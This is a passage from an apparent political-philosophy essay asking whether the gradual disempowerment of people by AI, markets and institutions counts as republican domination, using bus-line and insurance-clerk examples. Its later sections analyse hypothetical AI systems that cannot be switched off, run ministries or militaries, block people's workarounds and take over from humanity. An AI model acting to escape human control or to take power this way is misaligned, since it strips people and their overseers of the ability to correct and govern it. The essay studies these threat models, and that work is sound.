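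Whether the loss affects a basic liberty depends on the passenger. A retired surgeon who can easily spend £30 a week on taxis has lost a convenience. Someone living on a small pension may no longer be able to see a doctor or visit her friends, which people need to be able to do to function in their society. The basic liberty clause also explains why the drivers do not dominate one another. A driver who loses £2 a week can still get around, and she had as much influence over the service as any other driver.

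Unequal power is harder to establish. A non-driver's fare counts towards the 600 as much as a driver's. Jaarte says that the winners of an election do not dominate the losers, because each loser has the same sort of power over each winner. It is not obvious why equal votes should prevent domination if equal fares do not. He could answer that passengers who cannot drive cannot realistically withhold their fares, so they cannot use them as a threat. But people who lose every election may have just as little use for their votes, and Jaarte says that any harm to their status is distinct from the harm of domination.

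If having better alternatives is enough to make the drivers' power unequal, the definition will apply to many other crowds. Online shoppers would dominate a pensioner whose village shop closed for lack of customers, and families who moved to the city would dominate those who stayed behind and lost their school. This domination would be less widespread than in Dowding's problem, where everyone is dominated all the time, because it affects only people who are too poor or frail to do without something that others can easily give up. A defender of Jaarte might say that these cases show something about poverty and are not a flaw in the definition.

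The argument from status settles this case less clearly than the definition does. A pensioner waiting for a bus that no longer comes may feel that nobody cares whether she can leave the house. But the drivers were not asking her for anything, and her complaint is mainly against the town, which let the service close. Jaarte similarly says that a dominator who never interferes may show no disrespect himself, but that the state and the other people who leave him free to interfere do.

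### Who would the collective be in gradual disempowerment?

Jaarte does not discuss AI, but three groups might fit his definition.

| Possible collective | Shared propensity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses AI | To use it whenever it saves time or money | Most of the people who lose influence are also members |
| Employers | To replace staff when AI does the work more cheaply | Competition may leave them little choice |
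| AI companies and their investors | To move elsewhere if a government taxes or restricts AI | Some might gain from the restrictions |

Everyone who uses AI is too large a group to count as the dominating crowd. It includes the office worker who drafts letters with an AI assistant and later loses her job to one, and she has no more power over other users than they have over her.

Employers are a better candidate, because "automation" is a familiar public category and losing a wage can threaten many basic liberties. As AI replaced more labour, strikes would put less pressure on employers and power would become less equal. Employers as a crowd might then come to dominate workers without changing their behaviour.

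AI companies and their investors best fit the idea of a crowd that dominates without coordinating, because their case closely resembles capital flight. Suppose a government plans to tax AI heavily or to reserve certain public decisions for human officials. Dozens of companies separately say they would build their data centres in another country, and the government gives way. Voters learn not to ask for such policies again.

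Someone could build on this example to extend Jaarte's account to gradual disempowerment as a whole. As wages disappeared, more people would depend on whatever the owners of AI found profitable, and governments could come to fear losing those owners without the owners planning it. If Davidson is right that a few people would probably keep their influence while most lost it, power would be very unequal. A government that allowed this after years of public warnings could hardly claim ignorance, and citizens would have good reason to conclude that their society ranked them below the owners of AI. It would be strange for republicans to hold that a slave is dominated even when his master leaves him alone, but that people who had lost their incomes and their say in government to a small class of owners are not.

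An opponent could start from Jaarte's concession that diffuse pressure need not damage anyone's standing. The competition that pushes firms to adopt AI is very close to that kind of pressure. Jaarte's point about speed does not answer this objection, because it relied on capital leaving faster than an industry declines, and this process is gradual by definition.

In *Who Controls the Future?* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Cordelli denies that a diffuse collective can dominate, because being subject to its power does not harm people's status as having a master does. She thinks people whose future depends on investment markets feel powerless and detached rather than intimidated. Her objection would be strongest if the owners of AI eventually lost their influence too. No group of people would then have more power than the rest, so Jaarte's definition would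 no longer apply, even though the loss of options would be at its greatest.

How much Jaarte's concession matters depends on why diffuse pressure should leave people's standing intact. He says that such pressure need not send a message, but this explanation is somewhat weak. A worker whose factory closes because of foreign competition may well conclude that nobody thinks she matters, and newspapers and politicians can encourage or discourage that thought by how they describe the closure. It seems more important that nobody can bargain with diffuse pressure. Investors who threaten to leave want something from the government, which can keep them by giving in, just as Bart can save his fish by paying. In both cases people have to change their conduct to suit someone else, which is much of what republicans dislike about having a master.

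By that standard, Jaarte's account covers parts of gradual disempowerment, though not always the worst parts. AI companies that would leave if a government taxed them have this kind of hold over that government. Employers have the same hold over a worker who can keep her job by accepting less pay than the software that would replace her costs. But once the software costs less than she needs to live on, nothing she can offer will save her job. Her position is then closer to that of the pensioner at the bus stop than to Bart's, though she has more to lose than the pensioner.

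## Can markets, institutions and norms dominate without a dominator?

If software can do a worker's job for less than she needs to live on, she has nobody to bargain with. Theories that require a master, or a group that acts like one, explain little about her situation. Several philosophers reply that markets, laws and customs can dominate people, or at least that nobody can identify a dominator without first examining those structures. They disagree about what does the dominating, so an argument for one account may not support another.

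Iris Marion Young gives the broadest account in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990). She defines domination as institutional conditions that keep people from helping to decide what they do, or the conditions under which they do it. People live within structures of domination if others can set those conditions without reciprocation, either directly or through the structural consequences of what those others do. Young drops the intent condition, since these consequences include unintended side effects. She also drops the agency condition, since the people setting the conditions may be a social group, such as men or the rich, that has no procedure for making decisions.

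The 900 drivers on the bus line affect how the other 100 passengers can travel. It is unclear whether they do so without reciprocation, since every fare counts equally towards the 600. But if the passengers had no say in the rule that ended the service, the first part of Young's definition may be enough. Gradual disempowerment fits that part even better, because it consists largely of people losing their say over the conditions of their lives.

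The difficulty with Young's account is its breadth. It would count a well-paid surgeon as dominated if she had no say in how her hospital allocates beds. Young accepted that domination was this common, and wanted to make workplaces and public bodies more democratic. Her position is consistent, but it makes "domination" mean something close to "lack of self-government", which is a milder complaint than having a master.

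### Market pressure

In *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, Cordelli (2025) uses the term "radical republicanism" for the view that capitalism's distinctive wrong is a structural form of domination. William Clare Roberts finds a version of this view in Marx. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roberts's Marx compares market forces with a slaveholder because both prevent people from acting on their own judgement. A slave depends on his master's will, and a producer must make whatever is most profitable or lose her place to someone who does.

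The owner of Hammer Co. is in that position when a rival buys robots, regardless of what she thinks her staff deserve. She can respond only by selling better or cheaper hammers, which puts the same pressure on her rival. The market is not an agent and nobody has to intend the result, so this account drops both the agency condition and the intent condition.

An account of domination based on market pressure fits gradual disempowerment closely, because Kulveit and colleagues use the same pressure to explain why people hand tasks to AI. It applies to owners as well as workers. It fits the bus line less well, since a driver can afford to keep riding the bus. The account would therefore treat the two losses differently, though nobody intended either, because it separates cases by how hard it is to refuse. The intent condition ignores that difference.

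Any economy needs some way to tell people what is scarce, and it would be odd to call that domination. In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis distinguishes between two functions of prices, conveying information about scarcity and determining who gets what. In his example, two bosses each tell their cook to make an omelette with mushrooms instead of tomatoes. Bill runs an ordinary capitalist firm, so his cook understands that she may lose her job if she uses tomatoes. Rosa runs a firm under a scheme proposed by the political theorist Joseph Carens, in which firms pursue profits but taxes then equalise incomes. Her cook understands only that tomatoes would waste resources. Vrousalis objects to Bill's power but not to Rosa's. A defender of Roberts could similarly object only to markets that people must obey to earn a living.

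But Rosa's economy could still disempower people. If robots could make hammers with fewer resources, her firm would have reason to use them. The hammer-makers would keep an equal income, but nobody would need their work. A government that no longer needed workers or soldiers would have one less reason to listen to them, even if it shared out the money equally. Market pressure can explain why people hand over their work so quickly, but they could lose influence this way even if nobody had to make a profit.

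### Whether institutions dominate or only help dominators

Hasan (2021), in *Republicanism and Structural Domination*, argues that institutions dominate people, as slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hasan also holds that individuals as such never dominate anyone. Since slavery and labour law are not agents and have no intentions of their own, Hasan drops the conditions that a dominator must be an agent and must have intentions.

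Pettit and Lovett reply that an institution can give people the power to dominate but cannot itself dominate. Lovett wrote in 2010, "I reject the view that structures themselves dominate people". McBride (2015), in *Freedom as non-domination*, applies a similar distinction to markets, arguing that they are settings in which agents meet and that they may help a corporation to dominate but do not themselves dominate anyone. McBride allows that the unintended effects of markets, such as unequal health, may be objectionable for other reasons.

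Lovett supports his view with a story about an island where the law permits slavery. One night, all the slaveholders realise that owning people is wrong, and they leave for good. The law remains, but nobody is left to use it. Lovett thinks it makes no sense to say that the former slaves are still dominated.

Hasan calls the standard reply "the facilitation view" and objects that it makes a slaveholder too much like a bandit. On this view, both have uncontrolled power over someone, whether through law and custom or through a gun, and a whole society's authorisation of slavery is just a detail about where the slaveholder got his power. Hasan also describes people who currently have no master but cannot escape conditions in which someone may enslave them at any time.

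Republicans can reply to the first objection that the slaveholder's power lasts longer and covers more of a person's life. This is true, but it makes the difference one of degree, and many people will share Hasan's sense that it is a difference in kind. Lovett's island does not settle the second objection either. The islanders seem free because nobody can use the law against them, whereas people surrounded by potential slaveholders face others who could, even before they have a master.

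A critic applying Hasan's view to gradual disempowerment would have to say which institution dominates. Buying accounting software doesn't assign people a place in society the way slavery and labour law do. The best candidates are property and company law, which let owners keep what their machines produce. If those laws left most people dependent on the owners, Hasan could call this domination even if the legislators who wrote them knew nothing about AI.

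Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, draws a distinction that can help separate the disagreements. The source of domination is whatever gives someone the power, and the site is where that power restricts people. Either can be personal or structural, which gives four combinations.

| | People's dealings with each other are the site | The rules are the site |
|---|---|---|
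| A person's own strength is the source | A lone gunman demands money | A gunman makes the same demand, but an accomplice holds him to his word |
| Society is the source | A slaveholder gives orders | Courts impartially enforce apartheid laws |

In the least familiar example, a gunman says "your money or your life", and his accomplice will hit him with a rubber cosh if he shoots anyone who pays. The victim can therefore predict what will happen, but has no say in the rule. Blunt compares this with a state that bans religious dissenters from its best universities. An admissions officer who turns a dissenter away has no discretion, so she is not a dominator, although she supports a system that dominates.

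These cases suggest that the standard reply is right about slavery as a source of power, but wrong to assume that domination is always between a powerful person and a victim. Blunt largely keeps the agency condition, since he still looks for agents who shape the rules without being answerable to the people who live under them. Those agents normally make the rules on purpose, even if they do not foresee every effect. On the bus line, he would look to whoever chose the threshold of 600 rather than to the drivers.

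Blunt also considers a case with no dominating agent left. A legislator imposes apartheid and dies soon after. Machines that nobody can reprogram then enforce the laws. Even the favoured group cannot change its position, so it does not dominate the others, and the machines have no will of their own. Blunt tentatively allows that this could be "pure" systemic domination, but in 2015 he thought the case too remote to be pressing.

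A government that AI systems ran under rules its citizens could no longer change would be rather similar to the case of the dead legislator. However, Blunt says that systemic domination requires a system that is both arbitrarily imposed and outside the control of the people under it. The dead legislator imposed his laws. Gradual disempowerment would leave people without control, but the system might have grown out of thousands of purchases that nobody imposed on anyone. To count that as systemic domination, Blunt would have to drop the requirement that the system be arbitrarily imposed.

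### Unequal standing

Suppose a mugger points a gun at someone in a park. Pettit counts this as domination, but Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, asks when the domination begins. If it begins when the mugger points the gun, domination seems to consist in his act of interference. If it begins earlier, because he could point the gun at anyone, then he also dominates a man sunbathing on the grass who has never noticed him. Pettit's knowledge condition excludes people the mugger has not seen, but he would still dominate everyone he has seen.

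Gädeke's solution is that the mugger dominates only if social norms or laws support his power. In a society that tolerates the mugging of women, he dominates the women he notices but not the men, though he could shoot either. If the police and courts protect everyone equally, he is dangerous but dominates nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a man who has just escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. For a few minutes he has the power to kill the slaveholder, but it would be strange to call him the dominator.

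Gädeke distinguishes interpersonal domination, which requires a particular person with power that society supports, from systemic domination, which does not. A woman in a sexist society might live and work only with other women, so that no man has power over her. Pettit would say that she is at risk of domination. Gädeke thinks she already suffers it, because what her refusals mean and how seriously anyone takes her depend on other people's habits.

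Gädeke, following Thomas Wartenberg, calls the people who maintain those habits peripheral agents. They include the friend who laughs at a sexist joke and the juror who assumes that a victim was flirting. They need not intend to disempower anyone or even know the woman, so systemic domination does not require intent. Because Gädeke denies that a system has power beyond the people who act within it, systemic domination still requires agents, though in a weaker sense than Pettit's. This makes her view less radical than Hasan's, though writers often group the two together.

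Sharon Krause recalls that when she was a child, her mother insisted that she take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. Her mother presumably meant well and lived under the same norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that perhaps the norm dominated them both. Krause drew a different conclusion in "Beyond Non-Domination" (2013). She kept the intent condition, tying domination to conscious control, but argued that unintended bias can make people less free without dominating them. In her view, a theory of freedom therefore has to cover more than domination.

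Krause's approach suits the cultural side of gradual disempowerment. An office might come to expect its staff to let an AI assistant draft their reports. An employee who prefers to write her own may start to seem slow or vain, though nobody has forbidden it. Krause could say that the employee has become less free without having to show that any colleague dominates her.

For Gädeke, it would matter whom such changes left behind. In the bus case, the passengers' loss would be part of a pattern of domination if the town ignored the 100 of them because they were old, ill or poor, and would have acted at once for 100 lawyers. If the council could not afford another bus, the passengers would have lost an option but not necessarily any standing. The same test applies to AI. If officials stopped returning calls from people who own no AI systems, those people would have lost standing even if their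 incomes had risen.

Bryan, in *Class as a Form of Structural Domination*, connects this kind of inequality with markets. Markets favour people who enter them with property, and others come to depend on these owners for income and opportunities. Those others have less power at work, in society and in politics, though they are not subject to any one owner. Bryan argues that a general account of structural domination must include unintentional cases that arise from people's relative positions. A gradual disempowerment that left a few owners in charge would be such a case.

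### Powerful people and those who support them

Vrousalis thinks that Hasan's kind of account confuses what makes domination possible with whoever dominates. His own account keeps the dominator but adds a third party, whom he calls a regulator. Suppose a man finds a woman in a pit and demands an extortionate price to pull her out. He dominates her, but not structurally, since either of them could have fallen in. Now suppose that someone else, the regulator, pushes women, and only women, into pits. The man's power now depends on a practice that puts women at men's mercy.

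Regulators can be people, roles or norms. Vrousalis argues that the chief regulator under capitalism is the state, because it enforces the property rights that make workers depend on employers. But helping to cause domination is not enough to make someone a regulator. A man who trips over a wire and accidentally causes the death of a feminist leader may prolong patriarchy, but his clumsiness is not an expression of patriarchy. Likewise, a shopkeeper who buys accounting software may add slightly to the pressure on workers without being a regulator. An employers' federation that lobbies to weaken the rights of workers whom AI might replace is a much better candidate.

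Powerful people do not have to act together to dominate others. Vrousalis imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and 10 guards. A few prisoners become guards by squeezing through gaps in their cells, but there is little room for more, so the guards stay at about 1 per cent of the population without anyone planning it. Each guard enforces discipline because it benefits him. He may expect the other guards to neglect their duties, so he need not intend for them all to run the prison together.

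In a second version, guards and prisoners jointly elect a warden to improve everyone's lives. The proportion of guards still stays at about 1 per cent, though nobody meant to preserve it. Vrousalis compares this with liberal capitalism, where people can vote and still live under a form of power that their votes do not remove. The case also resembles the future that Davidson thinks more likely than universal disempowerment, in which a few owners keep most of the influence without conspiring to get it.

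This account keeps the agency condition for each dominator but not for the group. It also keeps much of the intent condition, since only the overall pattern can be unintended. In a blog post about the article, Vrousalis describes power as the ability to intentionally change someone's behaviour through incentives, and the article says that capitalists generally use their power deliberately, to profit from other people's work.

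That focus on work makes the account harder to apply when AI replaces workers. Vrousalis's worker must either cook for money or cook for its own sake with her employer's permission. Once a machine can cook more cheaply, the employer no longer wants her labour, so she no longer faces that choice. She may be worse off, but nobody is controlling her labour. The account therefore fits the period when employers can use the threat of automation in bargaining better than the period after they have automated.

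### Digital platforms and AI systems

Writers on digital technology also disagree about whether domination requires a dominator. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI has created a new form of unfreedom, but the powerful parties it names are familiar. It describes technology executives and foreign actors who can influence elections, and governments too slow to hold them to account. A strict republican could accept most of this, because an executive who can sway an election on purpose satisfies the intent, agency and knowledge conditions.

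In *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, Hoeksema argues that digital platforms have arbitrary power over their users directly, and indirectly by shaping the social, economic and technological structures around them. For example, a video platform can delete a journalist's account. It can also change how it ranks videos, which affects what newspapers must produce to find readers, including newspapers that have never used the platform.

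The platform remains an agent, so Hoeksema's argument does not require republicans to drop the agency condition. Indirect power is harder to reconcile with the intent condition, because the platform may change its rankings to sell more advertising without thinking about newspapers. In gradual disempowerment, a firm that supplies AI systems to a whole industry could have the same indirect power. Thousands of small firms that each buy those systems would not have it, because none of them shapes the structure by itself.

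Maas, in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, follows Pettit but argues that some seemingly innocent AI systems dominate citizens, whose basic liberties increasingly depend on these systems. Dependence alone cannot establish this, since a heart patient depends on her pacemaker but is not dominated by it. For Pettit, either the AI system must be an agent or the claim must be about the people who control it. If a bank's fraud detector freezes a customer's account and the bank can ignore her complaints, the bank is the obvious dominator.

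The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that seems to have no human dominator. In some warehouses, algorithms assign work and can cut the hours of people who fall behind, or dismiss them. The workers typically have no way to contest these decisions. But the firm chose the software and can presumably change it, so the republican can still say that the firm dominates the workers. The case for domination without a dominator would be stronger if any warehouse that overruled its software soon lost its customers, because the firm would then be under the kind of market pressure that Marx, as Roberts reads him, objects to.

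### When nearly everyone loses influence

Gradual disempowerment might leave a small group of people with most of the influence, or leave nobody with any. Structural accounts classify these outcomes differently.

| Account | Must anyone intend it? | Must there be a dominating agent? | A few people keep influence | Nobody keeps influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | No | No | Domination | Domination, since people have no say |
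| Roberts's Marx | No | No | Domination, of owners too | Domination while competition lasts |
| Hasan | No | No | Domination, if institutions put most people below the owners | Doubtful |
| Blunt | Normally, in making the rules | Normally, whoever makes the rules | Domination, if the few impose the rules | Doubtful, unless someone once imposed the rules |
| Gädeke | No | Only peripheral agents | Domination, if most people lose standing | Not domination |
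| Krause | Yes | Yes | A loss of freedom, and domination by anyone who has conscious control | A loss of freedom but not domination |
| Vrousalis | In each use of power, but not for the overall pattern | Yes | Domination while owners control people's work | Not domination |

Accounts based on unequal standing have trouble with the last column because they compare people with one another, though some of their defenders regard this as a strength. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally fast gunslingers, each able to kill the other, and argues that they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae replies that they depend on each other's will but that neither dominates, because neither ranks above the other. If everybody lost influence equally, nobody would rank above anybody else either.

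Gädeke makes a similar point about grammar, which constrains all speakers but does not normally raise some people by lowering others, and which all speakers help to change. Under gradual disempowerment, people who had lost all influence over their institutions would also be equal, but they could not help to change the rules. They would lack the authority to take part in making and interpreting the norms they live under, which is what Gädeke thinks domination takes away. Her reason for caring about domination therefore seems to apply to all of them, even though her definition excludes them.

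Gädeke could try to include cases of gradual disempowerment by treating AI systems as the group with higher standing. She sets aside gods and aliens whose power needs no human support, because she understands status as a practice among humans. But the AI systems in gradual disempowerment would need human support at first. A system that runs a ministry because officials defer to it depends on those officials much as a husband in a sexist society depends on jurors and neighbours. It is harder to say whether people could give software a social rank rather than merely obey it. If they could, Gädeke's account would cover more of gradual disempowerment than it first appears to.

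Market accounts avoid this difficulty because market pressure can constrain everyone at once, but they explain domination only while competition continues. Suppose one AI system eventually ran the whole economy, with no rivals and no need to make a profit. Nobody would face market pressure, yet people would have no more influence than before. Roberts's reading of Marx could explain how people lost their influence, but not why they were still dominated after competition ended.

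Young's definition covers this outcome most easily, because it depends only on whether people have a say. Pettit's theory may depend on the same concern more than he admits. McBride argues that Pettit's theory relies on a form of collective self-government, because it requires citizens to share in controlling the state. A republican could therefore object to a future in which nobody governed without claiming that a market, an institution or a norm dominated people. The objection would be that people had lost the self-government they need for protection against domination.

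## Does an unintended loss of options leave people open to deliberate interference?

After the bus service ends, the 100 people who cannot drive have to take taxis. If the town has ten competing taxi firms, a passenger who quarrels with one can ring another. If it has only one, the owner can refuse to carry anyone whose politics he dislikes, and that person may miss a hospital appointment. Nobody meant to give the owner this power, and he may not want it, but if he knows he has it, he can use it deliberately.

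The taxi owner example suggests the best reply for a republican who wants to keep the intent condition. When many separate choices remove people's options, the removal is not itself domination. But people who have lost alternatives depend more on whoever controls the options they have left. If nothing checks that person's power to interfere, he dominates them. The intent condition applies to what he could do with his power, regardless of how he gained it.

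### What it costs to leave a job

Suppose an insurance clerk earns £600 a week, and three other firms in town would hire her at £580. Her employer tells her to take a political poster down from her window at home or lose her job. If she refuses, she will be £20 a week worse off. To save money, each of the three firms then buys software that does clerks' work and stops hiring. Now she would have only a state benefit of £150 a week, so refusing would cost her £450 a week. Her employer has done nothing to bring this about, and her pay is the same as before.

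| Situation | Her weekly income without the job | Weekly cost of losing it | Can her employer dismiss her at will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three other firms are hiring | £580 | £20 | Yes |
| The other firms stop hiring | £150 | £450 | Yes |
| They stop hiring, but the state raises the benefit to £500 | £500 | £100 | Yes |
| They stop hiring, but a tribunal overturns unfair dismissals | £150 | £450 | No |

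The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that an employer's power is just her control over resources that the worker cannot get elsewhere, and so is not separate from the worker's cost of leaving. On that view, the employer controlled £20 a week of the clerk's income while the other firms were hiring, and £450 once they stopped.

The tribunal stops the clerk's employer from dismissing her over a poster, though it does not restore her alternatives. A higher benefit makes dismissal less costly for her but leaves the decision with her employer. A government can therefore reduce the domination that follows from a loss of options even if it cannot restore the options.

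In practice, the clerk would lose more than £20 a week by leaving, even while other firms were hiring. *Up Close and Personal*, a conference paper on domination at work, points out that a worker who finds a similar job at once still loses her security and her professional and social ties. Replacing her usually costs her employer very little. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls a threat to quit a "nuclear option", which few people would believe in a dispute about how to dress or when to take lunch. These difficulties are a problem for Pettit's suggestion that a well-functioning labour market could protect workers from domination. The other firms' software probably increased the clerk's existing dependence.

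Pettit's knowledge condition might delay the increase. The employer knows she can dismiss the clerk but may not know that nobody else would hire the clerk. She will probably find out when forty clerks apply for her next vacancy.

### Workers with no reasonable alternative

Gourevitch thinks the clerk was already dominated when four firms wanted to hire her. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, sets out his argument. People who own no land, tools or machines have no reasonable alternative to working for someone who does. They cannot steal or count on charity, and although some may become owners, not all can. Gourevitch takes this argument from nineteenth-century American labour republicans, who said that such workers "assent but they do not consent" to their contracts. In his view, a worker has many masters, because every owner who defends the unequal distribution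 of property helps force her to work for one of them. The owners need only intend to defend that distribution, and most will never have heard of her.

*Up Close and Personal* objects that this account counts too many people as dominators. A think tank employee may also defend private property, and so may the worker herself. Both help give her boss power over her, but only the boss has that power. The paper still accepts Gourevitch's practical point, because anyone who objects to bosses' power has good reason to change the laws and markets that produce it.

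That is close to the strict republican's reply about unintended losses. The three firms that stopped hiring helped put the clerk in her employer's power, but they gained no power over her. They even lost a little power, since they can no longer offer her a job with conditions attached.

Bryan also asks what makes an alternative reasonable. G. A. Cohen proposed that an alternative is unacceptable if it is both worse than the person's current situation and particularly bad. Serena Olsaretti suggests that an option is unacceptable if it leaves a person's basic needs unmet. By either standard, £580 a week is a reasonable alternative to £600, but £150 may not be if it does not cover rent and food. A benefit of £500 would probably be reasonable too. But the clerk's employer could still make her pay £100 a week for displaying a poster, so the strict republican has reason to consider the cost of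 leaving as well as whether the alternative is bearable.

Bryan argues that people can have reasonable alternatives to employment and still be dominated. Suppose the clerk quits her job to write a budgeting app. She has no boss, but nearly all her customers buy their apps from one online store, which can take a bigger share of her sales or stop recommending her app. Bryan distinguishes relying on other people, which is harmless and unavoidable, from depending on people who can set the terms without having to consider one's interests. The store may owe its position to millions of shoppers and developers who each went where the others already were. They didn't mean to make the clerk dependent on one store, but the firm that runs it now has power over her.

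A strict republican can accept this example, because the store's owner is a group agent that knows what it can do to developers. Bryan also counts dependence between people who do not know of one another as domination, which Pettit's knowledge condition rules out.

The usual remedies may not work when AI causes the loss. Robert Taylor, another republican, wants more competition between employers, so that workers can easily leave a bad one. This would help the clerk if too few firms were hiring, but not if software did her work more cheaply for all of them. A basic income would help if it were high enough. Bryan notes that some recent trials paid around $6,000 a year, which would not let many people turn down a job.

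### States that no longer need their citizens' work

Gradual disempowerment could increase a government's power over its citizens in a similar way. Suppose taxes on wages supply 60 per cent of a government's revenue. If workers strike against a bad law, the government loses money for as long as the strike lasts. As AI replaces workers, the share falls to 5 per cent, and the same strike costs the government very little. The officials may have done nothing to cause this, but they can now ignore people they once had to listen to.

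The state fits the standard republican theory more easily than the other possible dominators do. Roman writers called its power *imperium* and contrasted it with the *dominium* of private masters. A government is a group agent, its officials would soon learn how little a strike hurt them, and cutting off a critic's income would be a deliberate act.

It is less certain that the government's power would be uncontrolled. Its need for workers was only one restraint, and elections, courts and newspapers might continue to restrain it. Citizens would then have lost some influence without being dominated. Kulveit and colleagues expect these other checks to weaken too, but this is only a prediction.

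If the other checks did fail, a strict republican would say that the government dominated people even before it abused its position. Suppose it paid every citizen a generous income that it could withdraw from anyone at will. On this view, it would dominate them even if it never withdrew the income, for the same reason that a mild master dominates his slaves. The reply therefore covers some cases of relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little influence.

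### Owners of AI

A company that runs an AI system might gain the same kind of power as the app store. Suppose a hospital would have to spend £2 million to move its records to another supplier. Its current supplier could then charge almost £2 million more than its rivals before the hospital had a financial reason to leave. If patients have nowhere else to go, the supplier may have power over them as well.

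Most people would have no such direct dealings with an owner. If they had lost their wages and lived on a state income funded by taxes on AI companies, the state, rather than an owner, could cut them off. An owner could dominate them through the state, for instance by threatening to ruin the public finances unless the government silenced a critic. If Davidson is right about how few people run the companies that matter, some owners might be able to do this alone. If it took hundreds of owners, the strict republican would have to show that they had solved their coordination problem, because otherwise they would be only a crowd, like Jaarte's investors.

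People may also defer to owners before any owner has power over them. When Amazon looked for a site for its second headquarters in 2017, 238 American cities made bids. Bryan lists some of their offers, which included billions of dollars in tax incentives and infrastructure, an exclusive airport lounge and new street names. Countries that want data centres could behave the same way towards AI companies.

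*Up Close and Personal* admits that a town's efforts to attract an employer do not fit easily into an account that requires a personal master, but replies that these efforts invite a relationship of domination. People who oppose domination should therefore also oppose the conditions that make towns behave this way. This is a good reason to change those conditions. With this reply, however, the paper also concedes that a town can cut its taxes and weaken its laws to please a company that does not yet dominate it.

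### Could an AI system be a master?

On the standard view, an AI system can dominate people only if it is an agent, which for Lovett means that it acts on beliefs and desires. In *Digital Domination*, Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no wills and so cannot dominate anyone. They think government by algorithm could reduce domination, because it would leave less to the discretion of officials, whose judgement varies with hunger, mood and pride. But they add that if a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the decisions, and citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials. Otherwise the software may just pass on the will of the people who made it.

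This condition also applies to the warehouses where software sets people's hours, since the firm can change the software and so remains the dominator. Its power over the workers depends partly on what other firms do. A worker who loses hours can leave while other warehouses nearby are hiring. If those warehouses replace their staff with robots, the software becomes much harder to defy, even though its rules have not changed.

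If nobody could switch a system off, it would be harder to find a human dominator behind it. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers an argument that even such a system would not really pursue goals. According to this argument, pursuing goals requires a system to "give a damn", in the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase, which may require a body and a place in a social world. Bales takes the argument seriously but does not find it decisive, because future systems might care in this sense, and a system might pursue goals in a way that matters without caring at all.

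Republicans have a reason to accept the looser standard. On Pettit's account of agency, a hostile landowner differs from a flood because he adjusts to what people do. A program that applies a fixed penalty for lateness is more like the flood. Suppose an AI system ran a ministry's budget, detected how people got around each cut, and blocked every workaround. For people trying to keep their benefits, this would be much like dealing with the landowner, whether or not the system felt anything. This does not settle whether the system has desires in Lovett's sense, and he could reasonably say that it only behaves as if it does.

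Bales distinguishes three possible meanings of "disempowerment". People are dominated when someone has illegitimate power over them, and incapacitated when they can no longer build flourishing lives. Humanity is disenfranchised when it loses its influence over how civilisation develops. These can occur separately. In one of Bales's examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well there, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would be largely disenfranchised, though nobody need be incapacitated.

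Only some of these losses give another party power over people. Bales distinguishes power over someone from power to do things. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is disempowered by definition. But a researcher who cures cancer gains power to do things, and so do her patients. AI systems could therefore become very powerful without disempowering anyone. People can also lose power to do things without anyone gaining power over them, and then the strict republican's reply doesn't apply because there is no dominator.

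Bales thinks AI systems would plausibly dominate people, even without using their power, if they became capable and numerous enough and ran the most important military and economic systems. He is less sure that they would use that power. They might have reason to control people only while they were strong enough to do so but still needed human labour or feared human resistance. Far more capable systems might gain nothing from giving people orders.

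For a republican, a master who has lost interest in his slaves still dominates them, because he is still their master. Robert Sparrow makes the point in the title of an article that Bales discusses, "Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master". But Bales and Sparrow have in mind systems that hold power themselves. In a gradual disempowerment, officials might defer to an AI system for years while they could still overrule it. They would hold the power during those years, though they might be too busy or too trusting to use it.

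### Governments that fail to act

Suppose a government knows that firms are about to replace their clerks. It could raise the benefit to £500 or set up tribunals, but it does neither, and employers gain power over the clerks who still have jobs. On the standard view, the employers dominate these clerks, and the government has failed to protect them. The government itself dominates the clerks only if its power to withhold help is a power to interfere.

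If officials could stop the clerk's £150 benefit at will, they would clearly have such a power, since they could take away an income she would otherwise be entitled to. Refusing to raise the benefit is different, because it leaves her options as they were. But republicans do not always treat refusals as harmless. In his 1997 book, Pettit says that a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the customer. The political theorist Orlando Lazar mentions a much less serious case, in which a neighbour might refuse to lend him a screwdriver, so that he would have to buy one.

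The pharmacist's customer needs the medicine and may have no other way to get it. *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work* includes need in its account of economic freedom. It holds that workers, paid or unpaid, can lose this freedom when someone has an arbitrary power to undermine their access to the economic capabilities they need for civic equality. A republican could extend this definition to refusals, so that it covers the pharmacist but not the neighbour. It would then also cover a government that could leave people destitute by doing nothing, provided they had no way to make it act.

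A state that refuses to help people who own nothing plays a large part in closing off their alternatives, because it also enforces the property laws that stop them from farming unused land or taking food from a shop. A charity that neglects a village does not do this, so this extension need not imply that the charity dominates the village. The state's role is a reason to hold it to a higher standard, but it is a reason to call the state a dominator only if citizens cannot control what it does.

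Clerks can object to a government's unchecked power over them without knowing its motive. One minister might keep the benefit low so that clerks will obey their employers, and another might do so to cut taxes. The first is deliberately taking advantage of a loss that nobody intended, and she is more to blame. But if nothing checks either minister, both have the same power over the clerks.

### When competition binds everyone

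The political theorist Michael Thompson argues that employers often have too little choice to be dominators. In his example, a factory owner has to decide whether to dismiss his workers and move abroad, where labour is cheaper. Whatever the owner's character, market pressure will probably lead him to move, so Thompson thinks the workers depend more on the economic system than on him.

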